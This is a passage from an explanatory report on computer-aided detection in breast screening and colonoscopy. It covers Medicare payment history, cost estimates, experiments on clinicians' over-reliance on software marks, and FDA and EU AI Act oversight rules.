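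Payment was probably the main reason CAD use rose so quickly after 2001, but the evidence is only the timing of events, with no control group. The evidence that payment also kept clinics using CAD after 2008 is weaker.

### Countries that paid no such fee

In Britain, the health service runs breast screening as a programme, so clinics could not collect a CAD fee for each woman. The software had to justify its cost by improving detection or saving staff time. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues concluded that their work did not justify using CAD in the national programme, but they wanted evaluations of newer tools to continue.

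In the 2008 trial by Gilbert and colleagues, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers, which gave British screening services a reason to reconsider CAD. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used the trial's data to compare the costs of the two approaches over seven years, including equipment and further tests after a recall. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a scoping review, replacing the second reader with CAD in Britain cost an additional £227 per 1,000 women in a busy unit and £590 in a small one, or about 23 and 59 pence per woman. The same review reports that single reading with CAD would also cost more than double reading in Japan.

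*Transitioning to digital mammography for screening* describes a British service that bought digital equipment but not CAD, because its staff doubted that CAD was better than double reading.

Britain differed from the United States not only in payment but also in already having two readers for each mammogram. The University of Aberdeen's press release on the Gilbert trial, *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors' workload*, argued that CAD would help even more in countries with only one reader. If so, American clinics had a stronger clinical reason to buy CAD as well as a financial one. Comparing the United States with a country that had single readers but no CAD fee would better separate the clinical reason from the financial one.

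### What it cost

Lehman and colleagues estimate that Americans spent over $400 million a year on CAD. They cite 38.8 million mammograms a year, about 80% of them for screening, and report that 83% of the screening mammograms were digital with CAD. Multiplying these figures gives about 25.8 million examinations a year. These would cost $180 million at Medicare's rate of $7 each. Many private insurers paid $20 or more, and at $20 each the total would be $515 million. A total of $400 million corresponds to an average payment of about $15.50 per examination.

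In Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), Diana Miglioretti, the study's senior author, calls the $400 million cost estimate a likely gross underestimate because it uses Medicare's $7 fee. But at $7 each, $400 million would pay for 57 million examinations, far more than the country performs, so the estimate must already include the higher private fees. The true cost could be somewhat above or below it.

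The ASCO Post reports an analysis by Fenton's team that put Medicare's CAD-related costs over the study period at about $279 million. This consisted of $163 million in supplemental fees, $54 million for further tests and procedures, and $62 million for treatment of DCIS. Medicare therefore spent about 70 cents on further tests, procedures and treatment for every dollar it spent on fees.

CAD's value for money depends far more on how many extra cancers it finds than on the exact fee. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, so at $15.50 an examination, each extra cancer costs $15,500 in fees. In their own data, the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval is a gain in sensitivity of about one percentage point. With 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that would be one extra cancer per 20,000 women, at $310,000 in fees. The central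 estimate was a loss of sensitivity, which would mean the fees paid for no extra detected cancers.

### The case for ending payment

In a 2015 commentary published alongside Lehman's study, Fenton argued that Congress should rescind Medicare coverage of CAD, according to The Hospitalist's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy* (2015). He also thought society should hold back broad investment in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they worked in practice and justified their cost. Imaging Technology News (2015) quotes him as saying that CAD had yielded "no clear benefits" in a large and diverse group of women, so the country should question whether to keep paying for it.

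AuntMinnie's *Study* describes a Yale analysis with similar findings. Among 270,000 women with an average age over 75, Medicare's spending on digital mammography and CAD had no measurable effect on cancer detection.

Fenton allowed that CAD might once have helped. Pillar quotes his suggestion that better digital images could have "swamped" an effect that researchers might have detected earlier. This would help reconcile the old experiments with the new registry results, but it would be a weak reason to keep paying for CAD, because a clinic with digital images would gain little by adding it.

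Defenders of CAD had been answering this kind of argument for years. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2009 article by Birdwell whose title says that the preponderance of evidence supports CAD in screening. Linver had earlier objected that registry data were out of date. Lehman's use of digital mammograms only partly answered that objection, because the latest were from 2009, six years before the commentary. Manufacturers could fairly say that nobody had tested their current products in the same way.

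This objection would block almost any decision to stop paying, because software changes faster than researchers can follow patients. The two sides disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Fenton wanted proof of benefit before insurers paid, while a defender could reasonably say that a registry study with few unaided readings had not proved CAD useless. Fenton's standard seems right for a separate fee, since clinics that believed in CAD could still have used it at their own expense.

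Lehman and colleagues mention other possible advantages, such as less time spent searching for faint calcifications. These advantages don't require a fee either, because a clinic already benefits financially when its radiologists save time.

Fenton's appeal to Congress may have been unnecessary, because Section 104 set the extra payment only for 2001 and left later codes to the health secretary. The separate fee eventually ended through an ordinary revision of billing codes.

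### Folding the fee into the mammogram

On 1 January 2017, the American billing system deleted the two CAD codes then in use and replaced the mammography codes with new ones that included CAD, according to a notice to providers from the health insurer EmblemHealth (2016). Medicare kept its own older codes for another year because its computers could not yet process the new ones, and it changed the older codes' descriptions to match, according to RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017* (2017).

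CAD lost its separate fee when its billing code was combined with the one for mammography. A coding specialist quoted in AAPC's *Oncology & Hematology Coding Alert* explained that combining the codes made sense because clinics typically performed the two together. This stated reason was largely unrelated to Fenton's argument.

AuntMinnie's *Proposed 2017 MPFS is a mixed bag for radiology* reported that Medicare did not plan to reduce payment as a result of the change. AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* explains that, in the final version, Medicare paid more for a screening mammogram than it had for one without CAD in 2016, but less than it had for the mammogram and CAD together. Payment per screening mammogram therefore rose for clinics that had never used CAD and fell for those that had used it every time. Medicare still paid part of the old CAD fee, but it was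 now included in the price of every mammogram, so clinics no longer earned extra by running the software.

The change also ended the best national record of CAD use. The new codes cover a mammogram "including CAD when performed", so a claim looks the same whether or not the radiologist used the software. The 2021 review says radiologists still read most American screening mammograms with CAD. That is plausible, since clinics already had the software and gained no income by switching it off, but Medicare claims can no longer confirm it.

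### Paying for newer AI

Medicare had already begun paying extra for AI in radiology when the same review called it highly unlikely that insurers would do so. In September 2020, Medicare approved an add-on payment of up to $1,040 for hospital inpatients whose brain scans were analysed by Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to a suspected blocked artery. To qualify for this temporary payment, the company had to show a substantial clinical improvement over existing care, which it did largely with evidence of faster treatment. This was a higher standard than Congress had set for CAD. From the same fiscal year, however, devices the FDA had designated as breakthroughs could qualify without showing such an improvement.

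Medicare can assign a new hospital outpatient service to a payment band based on its cost, with no adjustment for how much patients benefit. In 2018 it began paying $1,450.50 for HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The Health Tech Investment Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced in April 2025, would keep AI services in these bands for at least five years. As introduced, it required FDA clearance or approval but no separate evidence that patients do better, so Medicare could again pay for software before there is evidence from practice that it helps. In July 2025, Medicare also asked for comments on how it should pay for software used in doctors' offices.

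The evidence for breast screening AI, including the MASAI trial, is now much stronger than it was for CAD in 2000, but some American women pay for the AI themselves. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, has charged about $40 for an AI-supported reading, which it could sell without first convincing an insurer that it helped patients. In late 2024 its researchers presented results showing a 43% higher cancer detection rate among women who paid. They attributed only about half of the difference to the AI, because women at higher risk were more likely to choose it.

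Medicare paid no separate fee for CAD in colonoscopy through 2025, but clinics could still earn more by using it because Medicare pays more for a colonoscopy when the doctor removes a growth. If CAD raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, as in COLO-DETECT, up to 8 more procedures per 100 would earn the higher payment. The real number would be lower because some of those patients would have had another polyp removed anyway. Clinics receive the higher payment without having to show that removing the additional growths, most of them small, prevents cancer.

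## Tests of safeguards and the rules for medical AI

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance on the software by changing when clinicians see its output, what the output shows and what clinicians know about its errors. Some of the most direct tests used lay people, and few tests of any kind gave separate results for cancers that the software missed.

### Searching before the marks appear

Under American rules for early CAD, radiologists were to search each mammogram before looking at the software's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested this order on people with no medical training. In each condition, participants judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancer pasted in. Of those 100, the simulated software marked the cancer on 60, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked.

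Each of the two experiments had 20 participants and included a condition in which the marks appeared with the image. The first compared this condition with one in which participants answered and then chose whether to see the marks. The second compared it with one in which participants always saw the marks after answering and could then change their answer.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
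| First experiment, marks shown at once | 26% | 30% |
| First experiment, marks optional | 32% | 17% |
| Second experiment, marks shown at once | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second experiment, marks always shown after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Participants asked for the optional marks on only 34% of trials and were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. When they did ask, false marks misled them more often than when the marks appeared automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

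The gain from searching an image before seeing the computer's marks came from images with a mark in the wrong place. Misses on images with no mark did not change significantly, and the share of correctly marked cancers that people missed rose from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that people who have already committed to an answer find it easier to dismiss a mark that contradicts it.

The benefit of searching first therefore depends on how many cancers the software marks correctly. The averages in the table appear to give the three kinds of cancer image equal weight. If so, participants missed about 40% of the cancers without a correct mark when the marks appeared immediately, and 26% when they searched first. With 60% of cancers correctly marked, searching first would lower total misses from about 20% to 17%, a gain of 3 points rather than 8. The gain would disappear once the software correctly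 marked about 74% of cancers. At 90%, searching first would raise misses from about 9% to 12%. These are rough figures from lay people, but they give little support to the idea that searching first protects patients however good the software is.

The experiment also doesn't resolve an older concern that people search less carefully when they know marks are coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019), in which people covered less of an image before the marks appeared than they did without the software. Kunar's participants had software in every condition, so their results can't show whether expecting it made their first search less thorough.

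The second look took about half a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first. Radiologists take much longer over both, so these times are a poor guide to how much time a second look would add in a clinic.

### Marks on request

A Dutch group showed readers the software's marks only where they clicked on the image. If the software had found something there, it outlined the region and gave a score for how suspicious it was.

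*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) tested this on four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms. The 120 cases included 40 cancers that screening had missed. The researchers also combined each reader's unaided score for a finding with the software's score afterwards, without showing the reader any of the software's output. The table gives the average share of cancers found at thresholds where readers would recall no more than 10% of healthy women.

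| | Unaided | Marks on request | Scores combined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

Marks shown on request helped the non-radiologists most. The radiologists gained less from these marks than from averaging the scores, though with four people that difference could easily be chance. Averaging is attractive as a safeguard because readers never see marks that could distract or reassure them.

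Marks on request added about 3 seconds to the 70 that radiologists spent on each case. Low uptake was less of a problem than in Kunar's experiment. On average, readers clicked on or reported all but 5 of the 41 regions where the software had correctly found a cancer, while about half of the false marks stayed hidden.

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared marks on request with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer. Ordinary marks made no difference, but marks on request raised the share of cancers the readers correctly located from 57% to 62% (p = 0.009), averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%.

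Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The unaided readings came from the sessions with ordinary marks, before the readers switched the marks on, so expecting the marks may have lowered the readers' unaided performance. Only the marks shown on request came with a score, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. The score may have helped as much as hiding the marks until readers asked for them. According to Health Imaging, the more experienced readers, who did better unaided, gained little or nothing.

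Neither Dutch experiment reported separate results for cancers that the software missed, although a reader who clicks on a real cancer and gets no response has a more specific reason to dismiss it than one who sees an unmarked image. Marks on request can help readers judge the places they click on, but they can't serve CAD's original purpose of alerting readers to cancers in places they never thought to check.

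### Scores and explanations

A score should help readers dismiss weak marks and take strong ones seriously. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, larger marks meant a higher estimated likelihood of cancer. Readers more often recalled women with larger marks on masses, even when the women were healthy. This is only weak evidence that mark size influenced readers, because suspicious-looking tissue would attract both larger marks and more recalls even if readers ignored the software.

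Current scores change how radiologists spend their time. In the 2025 Dutch eye-tracking experiment, they spent less time on low-risk cases and more on riskier ones. This is sensible if the category is right, but if the software has scored a cancer low, radiologists may spend less time on a case that needs more.

Explanations have been disappointing in tests. In Jabbour's trial, images meant to explain the predictions did little to protect clinicians from the biased model, and citations may have made a language model's wrong answers more persuasive to doctors working in dermatology. Explanations also take time to read, and they cannot help with a lesion that the software has missed.

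### Warnings

Researchers at the University of Warwick tested written warnings in three experiments, each with 40 lay people. In each experiment, half read that the software's marks were helpful and half read about their risks. They then searched mammograms for pasted-in masses, with simulated software that correctly marked 60% of the masses.

Participants in the first experiment received a warning that the marks were likely to cause missed cancers if used incorrectly, but it had no measurable effect. The second experiment used a much blunter warning that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored. Participants who read it made fewer false alarms on false marks and missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place. They did not miss more of the correctly marked cancers or take longer.

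Half the images in those two experiments had a mass. When the researchers cut the share to 10% in the third, the blunt warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. In the second experiment, it also made no significant difference on images without any mark. A warning may therefore help people resist a false mark without helping them find what the software overlooked.

Even the successes are hard to apply in hospitals. The comparison group had read praise of the software and been told to use it, so part of the difference may be due to their trusting it more than they otherwise would have. A hospital is also unlikely to buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it. A more realistic warning would name the kinds of lesion the product misses, but none of these experiments tried that.

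### Planted cases, feedback and unaided sessions

Readers get very little feedback on their misses in routine work. At English rates, a reader with 4,000 screening cases a year misses only about one plainly visible cancer a year that is found before the next screen. The software will have marked some of these cancers, so several years could pass before a reader learns of one that both missed.

Planted cases could supply that feedback much faster. Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can add such cases to ordinary work, but they did not test whether telling radiologists about their misses made them more careful. Reading 100 planted cases at 59 seconds each takes less than two hours. Most of the effort goes into choosing convincing images, inserting them, and making sure the clinic doesn't try to recall a patient who doesn't exist.

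There is little evidence that regular unaided sessions, the obvious precaution against deskilling, work. The Polish endoscopists already worked without AI on randomly chosen days, and their detection appeared to have fallen on those days. If they were saving their effort for days with the software, more unaided days would not necessarily help. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before they had it, but the researchers did not compare different schedules of unaided work.

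Unaided sessions also leave some patients' adenomas undetected. If the software raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 points, as in COLO-DETECT, then switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten means that doctors find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Testing doctors on recorded procedures would avoid this, but would not measure any loss of effort in ordinary work.

### Removing the human from low-risk cases

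If readers pay little attention to examinations with a reassuring score, a screening programme could stop having them read those examinations. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists in the control group found one cancer in about every 4,300 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on such examinations. At that speed, two radiologists would spend about 38 hours in total for each cancer found. In ordinary screening, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women and 59 seconds a reading, they would spend between five and six hours.

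Radiologists might find more cancers by spending those 38 hours elsewhere, for example on the examinations that the software rates most suspicious. The Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues is encouraging because detection rose even though nobody read the low-risk examinations, but recalls also rose, by more than the trial's limit. MASAI's design was more cautious and kept one reader for lower-scoring cases.

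Removing the reader is easier to defend where readers were finding almost nothing. But the programme then depends on the software continuing to work as it did in testing, because nobody would be looking at the images that would show a new fault.

### What American regulators ask

The FDA requires manufacturers of software that marks radiology images to show that it improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. Its 2022 guidance explains how to run studies that compare readers' performance with and without the aid. This is a reasonable test of whether a product helps on average, but a product can pass it while making readers worse at finding the lesions the software misses. Asking for separate results on those lesions would expose this, though most reader studies would need to include many more of them.

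After approval, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. That system is poorly suited to missed cancers, because a clinic will usually see one as an ordinary human oversight. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice.

When a facility learns that a woman it screened has developed breast cancer, American mammography rules already require it to review her earlier mammograms. If facilities also had to record what the software had marked on those mammograms, they would collect the information that the registry studies lacked. Medicare could make such records a condition of paying for AI, though it set no similar condition when it paid for CAD.

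### Automation bias in European law

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

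The experiments suggest that awareness is a weak safeguard. A manufacturer could plausibly try to meet the article's awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but a mild warning did not help the lay participants at Warwick. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the law neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The hospital, not the manufacturer, decides how many cases a radiologist reads in an hour and whether a second reader sees the first one's opinion. The article requires two people to confirm some biometric identification results, but it has no such requirement for medical images.

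These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that this category includes medical devices and that the rules were previously due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

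Medical AI may never come under Article 14 in its present form. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to adopt specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements. It also wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to a Romanian news report, Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

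Putting the duty on hospitals would at least give it to the people who control workload and reading order. Whether it would do more than Article 14 depends on what hospitals must measure.

### Disagreement over colonoscopy

In 2025, guideline panels considered largely the same colonoscopy trials and reached different conclusions. An international panel convened by the BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use of CAD, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against it.

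Both panels agreed that the software helps doctors find more adenomas. They were much less sure that it prevents cancers or deaths, and they had to weigh that possible benefit against more follow-up colonoscopies for patients whose small growths might never have harmed them. They therefore disagreed mostly about how much an uncertain benefit is worth. A patient willing to have several extra colonoscopies for a small chance of avoiding cancer could reasonably want the software, even if a health service with a long waiting list had good reason not to buy it. Long-term data on cancers would do more to settle the disagreement than another trial of adenoma detection.

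### How many misses a programme must collect

Suppose a breast screening programme wants to know whether its readers have started to overlook more of the cancers that the software misses. It decides to look for a fall in their sensitivity on those cancers from 54% to 33%, the gap on unmarked images in the 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. The number of cancers it needs in each period, before and after the change, is roughly:

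n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.54 and p₂ is 0.33. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is 7.84 × 0.4695 ÷ 0.0441, or about 84 software misses in each period.

If 5 women in 1,000 have a visible cancer and the software misses one in ten of those cancers, it misses one cancer for every 2,000 women screened.

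| Fall in readers' sensitivity | Software misses needed per period | Women screened per period |
|---|---|---|
| From 54% to 33% | 84 | 168,000 |
| From 54% to 44% | 388 | 776,000 |

A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would need more than three years to collect the 84 misses, and then up to three more years for the last interval cancers to appear. If it compared only 20 misses from each period, it would have about a 28% chance of detecting even the larger fall. It would need to screen even more women if it counted only images with no marks, because early software often marked something elsewhere on the image.

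The programme can assemble the first set right away by running the software on stored mammograms from before the rollout, picking out the visible cancers that the software misses, and checking how many of them the readers recalled at the time. An expert panel would have to judge which cancers were visible, without knowing what the readers had decided or which period the images came from.

Planted cases are a much quicker way to collect the second set. Twelve readers could each read seven planted software misses over a year, giving 84 readings. The programme should allow for more, because results from the same reader tend to resemble each other. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between one reader's results, it would need about 110 readings, which would take less than two hours in total. It could also show the software's output for half of the planted readings and hide it for the other half,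 with enough readings in each half. A busy winter or a change of staff would then affect both halves equally.
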